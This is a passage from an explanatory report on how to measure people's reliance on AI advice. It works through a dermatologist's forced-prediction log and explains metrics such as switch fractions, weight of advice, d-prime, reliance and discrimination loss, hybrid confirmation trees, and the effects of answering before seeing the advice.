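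The choice of formula matters as much as the name. Carla's log gives at least three rates of over-reliance:

| What counts as over-reliance | Divided by | Carla's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up a right answer for wrong advice | Cases where she was right and the classifier was wrong | 14 ÷ 28 = 50% |
| Giving up a right answer for wrong advice | All initial disagreements | 14 ÷ 76 = 18% |
| Any final answer that matches wrong advice | All wrong advice | 26 ÷ 40 = 65% |

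All three figures could truthfully be called Carla's rate of over-reliance. The first is the reverse of relative self-reliance. The second uses the formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix, and its denominator includes 48 disagreements in which Carla's initial answer was wrong. The third leaves out her initial judgments, so it also counts the 12 moles on which she and the classifier independently made the same mistake.

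Raees and Papangelis found that 16 of the 22 experiments reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 over-reliance, ten relative AI reliance and nine relative self-reliance. Eight reported agreement, eight switching and eight under-reliance. Five reported accuracy on initial disagreements only, which for Carla is (36 + 14) ÷ 76, or 66 per cent. This equals her switch fraction only because she happened to keep as many right answers as she gave up. Because the experiments share so few measures, it is hard to combine their results or to tell whether two teams who disagree have observed different behaviour.

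A simple remedy is to publish the raw counts. Anyone can calculate all the scores discussed so far from the few numbers in the table at the start of Carla's example.

### When the AI keeps making the same mistake

Even with the same formulas, scores would depend on which mistakes the AI makes. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people in the UK to decide from ten symptoms whether fictitious patients had a cold, flu or dengue fever. Each person worked through 60 cases with each of two AI tools. The researchers trained one tool on equal numbers of cases of each disease. For the other, they kept only 5 per cent of the cold and flu cases, leaving about 96,000 dengue cases and 11,000 of the other two combined. This unevenness, called class imbalance, pushes a model towards the most common answer.

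The researchers then picked 30 right and 30 wrong predictions from each tool. So participants saw two tools that were right equally often, but one strongly tended to diagnose dengue.

| Average score | Tool trained on balanced data | Tool trained mostly on dengue |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.58 | 0.75 |

Von Felten and colleagues suggest that people noticed the second tool's bias and stopped relying on it, even when it was right. This would explain why they kept more of their own correct answers with that tool and accepted far less of its correct advice. General distrust doesn't fully explain the results, though, because it should have made people resist both correct and incorrect advice. They accepted only 12 per cent of the tool's corrections, but still gave up a quarter of their own correct answers when it was wrong (a relative self-reliance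 of 0.75).

The choice of cases may partly explain the low score. The researchers told participants that dengue was very rare, with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe. But they generated equal numbers of patients with each disease, and the cases for the second tool included extra dengue patients. Someone who rejected a dengue diagnosis because the disease is so rare was reasoning sensibly from what they knew, but lost points every time the patient had it.

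A hospital could have the same problem. If Carla's classifier starts calling too many moles malignant after an update, her relative AI reliance may fall because she has learned to doubt its "yes", while she treats its "no" as before. Calculating the scores separately for "yes" and "no" answers would show this if the log is large enough. The experiment's tools were designed to be right only half the time, so the size of the effect may be quite different with a classifier that is right on 80 per cent of moles.

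### Weight of advice

Numerical answers need a different measure, because people can move part of the way towards the advice. Suppose Carla forecasts how many patients will come to a walk-in clinic on Monday, sees an AI's forecast and then revises her own. Researchers who run judge-advisor experiments call their measure of this the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

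If she starts at 40, the AI predicts 60 and she ends at 50, the weight is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means she kept her own number, 1 means she adopted the AI's, and a negative weight means she moved away from it. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, credit the formula to a 1997 paper by Harvey and Fischer.

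The formula becomes unstable when the first answer is close to the advice. If Carla's first answer is 58, the AI's advice is 60 and her final answer is 63, the weight is 5 ÷ 2, or 2.5. Yet she may have changed her answer only because she remembered that the clinic down the road is closed on Mondays. If her first answer is the same as the advice, the formula divides by zero and the weight is undefined.

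To handle such entries, researchers usually exclude those with a small gap, trim extreme weights, or do both. Trimming typically replaces weights below 0 with 0 and weights above 1 with 1. Carla's 2.5 would become 1, which records her as fully adopting advice that may have had nothing to do with her revision. Excluding small gaps removes the entries where she and the AI nearly agreed, but advice can matter there too. Across six experiments, Schultze and colleagues found that advice raised people's confidence more when it was closer to their own estimate, and that it could raise their confidence even when they gave it zero weight.

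The method of averaging can matter more than the trimming. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, had 69 people play the part of a city manager and forecast figures such as the number of applications to a grant programme. The advice came with one of three labels: the city's own "enterprise" AI, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. The researchers had in fact written all the numbers in advance. They summarised people's reliance in two ways:

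| Source of advice | Pooled weight | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

People moved more than half the way to the advice and relied most on the enterprise AI when measured by the first method, but moved less than half the way and relied least on that AI when measured by the second.

To get the average weight of advice, Liu and Sinchaisri excluded gaps of less than five units, trimmed the remaining weights to between 0 and 1, and averaged first within each participant and then across participants. For the pooled weight, they put all the rounds together and found the single weight that best predicted the final forecasts. If the gap is the advice minus the first forecast, and the movement is the final forecast minus the first, then

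pooled weight = sum of (gap × movement) ÷ sum of (gap²)

The pooled weight is an average of the individual weights, with each counted in proportion to the square of its gap. If someone moves 2 units toward the advice across a gap of 10 in one round, and 70 units across a gap of 100 in another, the individual weights are 0.2 and 0.7, and their ordinary average is 0.45. The pooled weight is (20 + 7,000) ÷ (100 + 10,000), or about 0.70, because the second round counts a hundred times as much as the first.

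The higher pooled weights therefore suggest that people moved proportionally further when the advice was far from their own forecast. Trimming and exclusions don't explain the difference, because Liu and Sinchaisri tried four minimum gaps, with and without trimming, and all the averages stayed between 0.38 and 0.45. Neither ranking of the sources is reliable, since the pooled weights have wide, overlapping confidence intervals and none of the differences between the averages was statistically significant.

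Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling*, propose dropping the ratio and fitting a regression model. In the version on a poster by Rebholz (2023), the equation is

final = weight × advice + (1 − weight) × initial + error

where the weight is an overall average plus an adjustment for each person and each task. The model never divides by the gap, so Carla's forecast of 58 no longer produces an absurd value, and an entry with no gap does no harm, though it adds no information about the weight. Unlike a single pooled weight, the model can also show how much people differ. It needs enough entries per person to do this well, and Liu and Sinchaisri, with only two rounds per person for each source, didn't attempt individual estimates.

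Rebholz used the model to reanalyse an experiment on whether people give more weight to advice from an algorithm than to identical advice from humans. Laypeople did, but experts gave less weight to advice overall and treated the two sources alike.

Schultze and colleagues found that people gave less weight to advice very near their own estimate or very far from it than to advice in between. If Carla's forecasts improve and move closer to the AI's, her average weight of advice could fall even though her attitude to the AI is the same. Whichever method an analyst uses, plotting the weights against the gaps between her forecasts and the AI's would help distinguish this from a real change in how she treats advice.

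### Changing an answer without any advice

The scores described so far count every change as an effect of the advice, but people also change their minds when they simply look again. In *(De)Noise*, Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024) had 643 people estimate the prices of New York apartments and then review their estimates under one of five conditions. The baseline group reviewed them one by one without advice, and people who saw a machine's advice were more likely than this group to change an estimate. Only the difference between the two groups can be attributed to the advice, and a log without a comparison group can't be used to measure it. Professionals can be inconsistent too. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues cite earlier research in which pathologists' assessments of the same biopsy sample at different times had a correlation of only 0.61 (a perfect correlation is 1).

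Yes-or-no questions make the problem worse. Someone revising a price can move toward the advice or away from it, but if Carla disagrees with the classifier and then changes her mind for any reason, she ends up with its answer. If she would reverse one answer in ten on a second look, she would switch to the classifier's answer on about eight of her 76 disagreements even without seeing it.

She kept all 124 answers that the classifier had matched. If she reversed one in ten regardless of the advice, she would have changed about 12 of those, which suggests that she isn't so changeable. This is weak evidence, though, because seeing the classifier agree probably makes her less likely to reconsider.

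A better check is to withhold the advice on some random entries and still ask for a second answer. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) describes an experiment in which 46 participants judged which side of a screen held more dots, usually received an adviser's opinion, and then answered again. On four extra "null trials" in a block, they saw a silent silhouette instead of an adviser. The researchers included these trials to encourage meaningful initial confidence ratings, so null trials may also reduce the careless first answers that weaken a forced-prediction log.

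In Carla's case, the software should still run the classifier on the null entries but hide the result. The analyst can then compare her switches with her changes on the null entries where the hidden result disagreed with her first answer. Those moles are likely to be harder than average, and she may be more inclined to change her answers on them even without advice. Comparing her switches with her changes on all null entries could therefore make the advice look more influential than it was.

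Some datasets have no initial judgments, only one group that saw advice and another that didn't. *Beyond AI advice* estimates acceptance from the difference between the groups. Suppose 40 per cent of doctors without advice disagree with the classifier about a mole, and only 10 per cent of doctors with advice do. The advice has removed 30 of the 40 points of disagreement, so the estimated acceptance rate is 75 per cent. This method allows for spontaneous changes, because both groups answer under similar conditions apart from the advice. It can't identify which doctors changed their minds, and doctors who moved away from the advice cancel out some of those who moved towards it. Where the unaided group unanimously agreed with the AI, the paper sets the rate to zero. This pulls the average down even though there was no disagreement for the advice to change, whereas a switch fraction would leave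 those cases out.

Groups are harder to compare if one has already used AI, because earlier advice may have changed people's initial judgments. The AEA RCT Registry's entry for *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment* (2026) describes a trial of 102 people with experience leading others. About half received helpful AI advice on two business cases. Everyone then gave an initial answer to a third case, about whether to keep funding a doomed project, and afterwards received misleading advice to launch it.

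If the earlier advice changed some of those initial answers, it also changed who disagreed with the AI on the third case. Comparing switch fractions would then mean comparing different kinds of people in each group, even though the researchers assigned the groups at random. The registered plan avoids this by scoring everyone. It numbers the three possible answers 0, 1 and 2, with the AI's recommendation as 2, and counts how many steps each person moves towards it, counting steps away as negative. Someone who chose the AI's option from the start can't move any closer, so the plan also includes a check on whether the two groups began with similar answers.

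## Working out when deferring was the right choice

On 14 of her 200 moles, Carla switched from a correct answer to the classifier's wrong one. She had to decide before the biopsies, when those 14 moles may have looked much like the 36 on which switching corrected a mistake. A supervisor who reads those rows after the biopsies might overlook this and tell her that she should have trusted herself.

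*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls the supervisor's standard outcome-graded reliance. By that standard, people rely on an AI appropriately when they accept its correct advice and reject its wrong advice. Suppose a bank's model gives the same advice on two loan applicants with identical details, and one repays while the other defaults. A loan officer who followed the advice both times would have relied on it appropriately once and inappropriately once, although she had no way to tell the applicants apart.

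Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, which means accepting the AI's answer when there is good reason to expect the AI to do better than the person. To judge Carla by this standard, the supervisor needs to know how likely the classifier was to be right when it contradicted her.

### The odds in a disagreement

Carla is right on 70 per cent of moles and the classifier on 80 per cent. That doesn't give the classifier an 80 per cent chance of being right when they disagree, because Carla's contrary opinion is some evidence against it. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. If their errors are independent, the two ways of disagreeing have these chances:

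- The classifier is right and Carla is wrong: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24
- Carla is right and the classifier is wrong: 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14

When they disagree, the chance that the classifier is right is therefore 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63 per cent. This fits Carla's log, in which the classifier was right on 48 of their 76 disagreements.

Without further information, her best policy is to switch every time. She would then be right on 160 moles, compared with 140 if she never switched. If she matched the odds by switching on a random 63 per cent of disagreements, she would settle about 41 of the 76 correctly instead of 48.

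Carla often has further information, such as how sure she is. When a person and an AI disagree, the odds that the AI is right are its usual odds of being right divided by the person's. For Carla that is 4 ÷ 2.33, or about 1.7 to 1. Suppose she is right on 90 per cent of the moles she feels certain about, or odds of 9 to 1. If the classifier is still right on 80 per cent of those moles, its chance of being right when it contradicts her falls to 31 per cent, and she should keep her answer. On moles where she is nearly guessing and is right only 55 per cent of the time, its chance rises to 77 per cent. The classifier may also do better on easy moles, so an analyst should calculate both accuracies from rows with the same confidence rating.

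Other kinds of information can serve the same purpose. Fok and Weld give the example of photographers who usually leave exposure on automatic but override it in snow, where they know it tends to fail. Similarly, someone who knows that an AI almost never raises a false alarm can accept its alarms and check only its all-clears.

A doctor's errors and a classifier's are rarely fully independent, since a blurred photograph can mislead both. The more errors they share, the less often they disagree, but the stronger the case for deferring when they do. Suppose Carla and the classifier were both wrong on 15 per cent of moles instead of 6 per cent, with the same overall accuracies. They would disagree on only 20 per cent of moles, and the classifier would be right on three-quarters of those. On yes-or-no questions, whichever is more accurate overall is right in most of their disagreements, however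 much their errors overlap.

All of this assumes that every error is equally bad. If Carla suspects melanoma and the classifier's answer is "benign", wrongly switching could lead to the patient's death, while wrongly refusing to switch would lead to a needless biopsy. Even if "benign" has a 63 per cent chance of being right, the 37 per cent chance that it is wrong is enough to justify the biopsy.

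### Too much deference, or deference on the wrong cases

Guo and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general method. They compare a person with a hypothetical rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer. This decision-maker knows how often the person and the AI are each right in such cases, and chooses the answer with the higher expected payoff. The payoff can be based on accuracy alone, or it can penalize a missed melanoma far more than a needless biopsy.

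The method uses four scores:

- The **baseline** is what the rational decision-maker would get by always using the person's answer or always using the AI's, whichever is better.
- The **benchmark** is what the rational decision-maker would get by choosing case by case.
- The **constrained benchmark** is the best the rational decision-maker could do while choosing the AI's answer in the same share of disagreements as the person did.
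- The **actual score** is what the person got.

The gap between the baseline and the benchmark is the most that combining the two judgments could add. Guo and colleagues express two kinds of loss as shares of that gap:

reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

Reliance loss comes from deferring too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss comes from deferring on the wrong cases. To see the difference, suppose Carla had rated her confidence as high or low, and her 76 disagreements with the classifier divided like this:

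| Carla's confidence | Disagreements | Carla right | Classifier right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 26 | 18 | 8 |
| Low | 50 | 10 | 40 |

A rational decision-maker who knew these figures would keep Carla's answer when her confidence was high and switch to the classifier's when it was low. That would settle 58 disagreements correctly. Adding the 112 moles that both got right from the start gives a benchmark of 170 correct answers. Always using the classifier's answer gives the baseline of 160.

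The rational decision-maker would switch 50 times, as Carla did, so the constrained benchmark is also 170 and her reliance loss is zero. But she was right on only 162 moles, so her discrimination loss is 8 ÷ 10, or 80 per cent. She switched her answer on the wrong moles, and telling her to trust the classifier more, or less, would not fix that.

Whether Carla seems to have relied on the classifier too much or too little depends heavily on what information the rational decision-maker has. If it sees only the two answers, it would switch on all 76 disagreements, and Carla would seem to have relied on the classifier too little. She would seem to have relied on it slightly too much if the rational decision-maker had perfect hindsight, because it would then switch only on the 48 disagreements where the classifier was right. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate a range. They get the upper limit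 by treating every case as unique, so that the rational decision-maker always picks the right answer. They get a more cautious lower limit by grouping similar cases and finding the best choice for each group.

Separating the losses can change how we interpret an experiment. Guo and colleagues reanalysed one in which people answered multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with help from an AI. The original researchers suspected that the AI's explanations had led people to over-rely on it. People did rely on the AI more than the rational decision-maker would have, but this caused very little loss. Most of the loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. Better information about where the AI tends to fail would probably have helped more than a general warning to be sceptical.

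In another experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than they were that always following it beat what people achieved in almost every condition, and even the rational decision-maker gained little from the human answers. Guo and colleagues conclude that the task was badly suited to studying whether people and AI do better together. It would also be a poor choice for a forced-prediction log meant to test whether people add anything to the AI's advice.

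The method assumes that the person picks one of two existing answers, so it doesn't suit forecasts that end up between the two. Discrimination loss also can't show whether Carla misjudges the classifier or herself. If she is overconfident about moles on the scalp, for example, more information about the classifier may not help.

### Scoring the ability to tell good advice from bad

Signal detection theory is a simpler way to separate discrimination from a general readiness to accept advice, because it requires no model of what a rational person would know. It needs only two figures from Carla's log: the hit rate, which is the share of correct opposing advice that she accepted (75 per cent), and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of wrong opposing advice that she accepted (50 per cent).

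The theory assumes that each piece of opposing advice seems more or less convincing to Carla, and that she accepts any advice above a certain threshold. Correct advice tends to seem more convincing than wrong advice, but the two overlap. If each kind forms a bell curve of the same width, the two rates reveal how far apart the curves are and where her threshold lies:

d-prime = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

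criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into the number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Since z(0.75) is about 0.67 and z(0.50) is 0, Carla's d-prime is about 0.67 and her criterion is about −0.34.

A d-prime of 0 would mean that she couldn't tell correct advice from wrong advice. Hers is modest. If someone picked one correct and one wrong piece of opposing advice at random, the correct one would seem more convincing to her about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A negative criterion means that she tends to accept opposing advice, and a positive one would mean that she tends to reject it.

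It makes sense for her to lean somewhat towards accepting the classifier's advice, because it is right in most of their disagreements. Under this model, her best criterion would be about −0.80. She would then accept 87 per cent of the correct advice and 68 per cent of the wrong advice, and gain about one more right answer in 200 moles. Doubling her d-prime while keeping her present criterion would gain her about eight. She would therefore benefit more from getting better at telling good advice from bad than from adjusting how much she trusts the classifier.

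How she could do that is less clear. Fok and Weld argue that an AI's explanation helps only if it lets people check the answer. If the question is whether a maze has a way out, people can easily check a path the AI has drawn, but a highlighted patch on a mole doesn't let them check whether the mole is malignant. Fok and Weld compiled 29 sets of results from earlier studies. In all five where the explanation allowed checking, the person and AI together did better than either one alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three they did about as well without the explanation.

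Even perfect discrimination doesn't guarantee good decisions. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, sorting images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10 per cent of the time. Both can always tell when the AI is right, and they answer for themselves when it is wrong. With the AI, Avery's accuracy rises from 80 to 82 per cent, and Blake's rises from 50 to only 55 per cent. A log should therefore include final accuracy alongside d-prime.

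Small logs also make d-prime very uncertain. Carla's false-alarm rate comes from just 28 moles, and a rough 95 per cent interval for her d-prime runs from about 0.1 to 1.3. D-prime has no finite value if someone accepts all of the correct advice or none of the wrong advice, because z is then infinite. Analysts usually adjust such rates slightly away from 0 or 100 per cent.

### What people did across ten datasets

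*Beyond AI advice*, by Berger and colleagues, provides the best evidence on how people generally compare with Carla. It reanalyses ten datasets containing over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. In some, dermatologists judged skin lesions or endoscopists judged growths in colonoscopy videos. In others, mostly lay participants judged product reviews, news headlines, suspected deepfakes, or whether an offender would be arrested again.

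People and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. The AI was right in about 62 per cent of these disagreements, which made up 21 per cent of all cases, and wrong in the rest, which made up 13 per cent. Its success rate was almost the same as in Carla's log, but people behaved quite differently from her. They adopted the AI's opposing advice in only 34 per cent of the cases where it was correct, and rejected it in 80 per cent of the cases where it was wrong.

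Those averages imply a d-prime of about 0.43 and a criterion of about +0.63. People were somewhat worse than Carla at telling good advice from bad, and they leaned towards keeping their own answers, whereas she leaned towards switching. They settled roughly 52 per cent of disagreements correctly, so they would have been right more often if they had always accepted the AI's answer. This agrees with the older finding that people give advice too little weight.

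The averages combine tasks with very different results. On the hotel reviews, people were right 51 per cent of the time and the AI 87 per cent, so simply accepting more advice would have improved accuracy considerably. On the book reviews, people were right 88 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent, so a general change in trust would have made little difference. Berger and colleagues also found no consistent difference in criterion between strong and weak performers, so the people with the most to gain from the AI's advice were apparently no more willing than others to take it.

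In four of the ten datasets, different people worked with and without advice, so the adoption rates for those datasets are estimates based on comparing the groups. This method can make people seem less willing to adopt advice than they are.

### Letting a second person break the tie

If people are bad at deciding when to accept advice, one solution is to take that decision away from them. Berger and colleagues tested one such arrangement, which they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI answer separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, decides between them.

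Suppose a colleague who is also right on 70 per cent of moles decided the 76 cases where Carla and the classifier disagreed. He would get about 53 of them right, bringing the total to 165 correct answers, compared with 162 when Carla weighed the advice herself. Both doctors would only have to judge whether each mole was malignant, without also judging whether to trust the classifier.

This arrangement was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. The pooled improvement was 4.45 points (95 per cent interval 3.73 to 5.27). Tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71 per cent of the disagreements where it was right, about twice the rate at which people adopted correct advice.

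But when the AI was wrong, the arrangement was 11.9 points less accurate than people who received advice. It was 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right. Tiebreakers rejected the AI's wrong answer in only 47 per cent of disagreements, which suggests that cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too. The arrangement was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77 per cent of the time. In a hospital where the AI's rare errors are also the most dangerous ones, higher average accuracy might not justify doing worse on those cases.

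The tiebreaker arrangement also takes more work. The average share of cases needing a tiebreaker ranged from 22 to 49 per cent in the main results, although the figure for expert endoscopists is 20 per cent in a supplementary table. The comparison with ordinary AI advice is therefore a little uneven, since a doctor given that advice might also do better if she could consult a colleague on her hardest cases. Berger and colleagues suggest saving the most skilled people to break ties. When they grouped people by skill, the arrangement was generally less accurate than AI advice if the tiebreaker came from the weakest third.

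Even when the AI explained its advice, people who received it usually did worse than the tiebreaker arrangement. The arrangement did better in 11 of 16 comparisons, about the same in two and worse in three. Those three all involved the fake hotel reviews, where a human tiebreaker is barely better than a coin flip.

All these results come from simulations. Berger and colleagues paired up answers that people had already given alone, so no tiebreaker knew there was a disagreement. In a real clinic, a doctor called in only for disputed moles would know that someone had disagreed with the AI, which could change how she examined the moles.

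### When the AI is far better than the person

Carla and her classifier are fairly evenly matched, as were people and AI in several of the ten datasets. Such even matches are becoming less common. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses cases step by step. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system found the expected diagnosis in 83 per cent of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians found it in 36 per cent with textbooks and online references, and in 22 per cent without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and physicians 47 per cent.

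*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the same benchmark, describes how the complex cases work. The doctor or AI chooses which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis. A language model that has the case file answers each request.

The calculation for disagreements needs a small change here, because a case has many possible diagnoses and both sides can be wrong in different ways. If errors are independent, the AI is right in about 90 per cent of the complex cases where only one side is right, and in about 82 per cent of such emergency cases.

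Under the same assumption, a physician would have few chances to improve on the AI by overriding it. Of the 304 complex cases, she would be right and the AI wrong in about 19, while the AI would be right and she would be wrong in about 161. If she kept her correct answer in half of those 19 cases, she would add about nine correct diagnoses to what the AI achieves alone, but rejecting the AI's correct answer in nine of the 161 would cancel that gain. If she rejected correct advice as often as people did in Berger and colleagues' datasets, she would lose more than 100 correct diagnoses.

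These results don't show that doctors should defer to the system on the ward. The cases were simulations, and as EconoTimes notes, Microsoft compared the system with individual physicians rather than the specialist teams that would often handle such patients. The comparison also didn't test what physicians do with the system's advice. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to compare the system's assessments of patients with physicians' independent ones. The study will produce a forced-prediction log if researchers also record what physicians decide after seeing the system's assessment.

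### What the log is for when deferring is usually right

Asking a doctor for her own answer before she sees the AI's can help find the AI's errors, even if the AI is right in nine disagreements out of ten and she never acts on her own answer.

An AI and a doctor might each judge the same 10,000 yes-or-no cases, with the AI right 99 per cent of the time, the doctor right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors independent.

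| | Cases | AI errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor and AI agree | 7,940 | 20 |
| Doctor and AI disagree | 2,060 | 80 |

The AI is right in 96 per cent of the disagreements, so a doctor with no other information should defer every time. But the disagreements also include 80 of the AI's 100 errors, so a hospital that sent all 2,060 of them for a second look would find most of the errors while reviewing about a fifth of the cases. Reviewing only the disagreements where the doctor had been confident would probably find a good share of the errors with much less work.

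This depends on the doctor keeping her skill. If her unaided accuracy fell to 60 per cent, the disagreements would nearly double to 4,020 and contain only 60 of the AI's errors. It also depends on her making different mistakes from the AI, which she may not always do, since tiebreakers did poorly when the AI was wrong. A hospital should therefore also review a random sample of the cases where she and the AI agreed.

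Another reason to involve a person is accountability. Berger and colleagues point out that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can bear legal and ethical responsibility for a decision, and that the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight in high-stakes uses. But Fok and Weld think it naive to believe that a person provides meaningful oversight when the AI far outperforms that person and its explanations mainly produce blind trust.

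A forced-prediction log can show whether the doctor formed her own view before she deferred, though it can't make that oversight effective. To review a case fairly after something goes wrong, the hospital should also keep the best estimates available at the time of how accurate she and the AI were on that kind of case. An investigator could then ask whether deferring was reasonable given what she knew, instead of blaming her for every switch that turned out badly. Doctors blamed in that way would have good reason to keep their own answers even when the AI was much more likely to be right.

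## How writing an answer first changes the judgment being measured

Carla switched to the classifier's answer on 50 of the 76 moles where she initially disagreed with it. Each time, she had just committed to an answer of her own, which most people who use AI never do. In an ordinary clinic, the classifier's result might appear beside the photograph, and she would answer only once. Her switch fraction of 66 per cent could therefore be higher or lower than how often she normally defers.

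Psychologists call it reactivity when measurement changes behaviour. It can affect any study that measures people before and after a treatment. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *A Holistic Bayesian Approach to Addressing Measurement Reactivity*, give an example from suicide prevention. Control group participants, who received no treatment, scored higher on a measure of attitudes to suicide the second time they took it. When researchers shortened the first questionnaire and estimated the missing answers statistically, this apparent improvement disappeared.

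### Why the effect could go either way

Committing to an answer might make Carla less willing to change it. Once she has entered "suspicious", she may interpret the photograph in a way that supports that answer. In experiments by Yaniv and colleagues (2012), some participants could form their own opinion before seeing other people's, while "blindfolded" participants could not. Those with their own opinion stuck to it and made less accurate estimates than the blindfolded participants, but were more confident.

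Having to answer first might also make Carla examine the mole more closely. She would then have better grounds for rejecting wrong advice, and might reject more of it without rejecting more correct advice.

Other effects would increase switching. If Carla knows help is coming, she may enter a rough guess and give it up easily. If the classifier contradicts her straight after she answers, that may also unsettle her when she was right. She might have disagreed with the classifier and moved on if its result had been on the screen from the start.

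These effects can cancel out, so answering first may change how people reach their decisions even if two groups defer at similar rates.

### Cognitive forcing

Much of the research on answering first aimed to reduce over-reliance, not to measure it. Doctors already used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt quick, intuitive judgments. Psychologists call such devices cognitive forcing functions, and asking people to decide before they see an AI's recommendation is another example. Green and Chen tried this in 2019 and found that it made people's predictions only marginally more accurate.

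Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs on 199 online workers. Participants saw a picture of a meal, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, and picked a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. In one design, people answered before seeing its suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they had to click to see the suggestion, and in the third they waited 30 seconds for it. The researchers compared these designs with two that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and with no AI.

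The results for choosing the ingredient were:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced the harm from wrong suggestions, but people with no AI still did much better on the same questions. Forcing made almost no difference to overall accuracy.

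The table combines all three forcing designs, although later papers sometimes cite this experiment as evidence that answering first reduces over-reliance. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the designs, but each person saw only three wrong suggestions per design, so this is weak evidence that they worked equally well. The experiment supports interrupting people in some way before they accept advice, but it doesn't show how much a written first answer contributes.

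### Radiologists who read the X-ray first

A more direct test compares two protocols. In the one-step protocol, people see the case and the advice together and answer once. In the two-step protocol, they answer, see the advice and answer again. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) ran this test in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists, 11 using the one-step protocol and eight the two-step. All examined the same 40 X-rays of dogs and recorded which of 33 possible findings were present. The AI gave a confidence level for every finding and marked those at 60 per cent or above with a red triangle.

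The one-step radiologists recorded 71 per cent of the flagged findings as present, compared with 65 per cent for the two-step radiologists. The difference is clearer near the threshold, where the AI's confidence was almost the same but only some findings had a triangle:

| AI's confidence | One-step: recorded as present | Two-step: recorded as present |
|---|---|---|
| 55–59%, no triangle | 20% | 25% |
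| 60–65%, triangle | 48% | 40% |

Fogliato and colleagues fitted a curve to all the data and estimated that the triangle itself raised the chance of recording a finding by 24 percentage points in the one-step group and 11 in the two-step group.

The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, and switched to the AI's answer in about 5 per cent of their initial disagreements with it. Judging by that rate alone, the AI seems to have hardly influenced them.

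The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much a log of the two-step answers could understate the AI's ordinary influence. After seeing the AI's results, the two-step radiologists added 47 flagged findings, or about 4 per cent of all those flagged. The figures imply that they had already recorded about 61 per cent. If the one-step radiologists would also have found 61 per cent unaided, the AI led them to accept about a quarter of the flagged findings they would otherwise have left out, compared with about a tenth for the two-step group. The log could therefore have understated the AI's ordinary influence by more than half, though both estimates are very uncertain because there were so few radiologists.

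Some of this reluctance may have come from the form. A radiologist who has just answered 33 questions about a dog has to reopen finished work to change one answer. Carla has only one answer to reconsider, so she might revise it more readily.

Answering first didn't make the radiologists noticeably more accurate. Overall accuracy was 91 per cent in the one-step group and 90 per cent in the two-step group, which answered first, compared with 94 per cent for the AI alone. On the findings experts were least likely to disagree about, the one-step group was more accurate than the two-step group when the AI was right (96 against 94 per cent) and less accurate when it was wrong (62 against 66 per cent). Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image.

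In an earlier study by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), online workers predicted whether defendants would be arrested again, and saw an algorithm's prediction either immediately or after making their own. The study found no clear difference in accuracy either. But when Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data against their rational benchmark, they found that people who answered first relied on the algorithm at closer to the best rate, though they were slightly worse at choosing when to rely on it. So asking people to answer first may correct how readily they defer overall without helping them recognise bad advice.

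### Face matching, where answering first didn't reduce agreement

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right on 92.5 per cent of the pairs.

In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer immediately on half the pairs and had to press a key to see it on the other half. They asked for it 26.5 per cent of the time, and their overall accuracy was similar either way. When they did ask, they tended to follow the advice, probably because they asked when they were unsure. In the second experiment, all 77 participants always saw the AI's answer but sometimes had to request the similarity score behind it. They requested it for 12.6 per cent of pairs and were then less likely to agree with the AI, perhaps because they asked when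 they already doubted it. The reason people ask for help may therefore depend on what they have already seen. Neither experiment recorded an initial judgment, so we can't tell who changed their mind.

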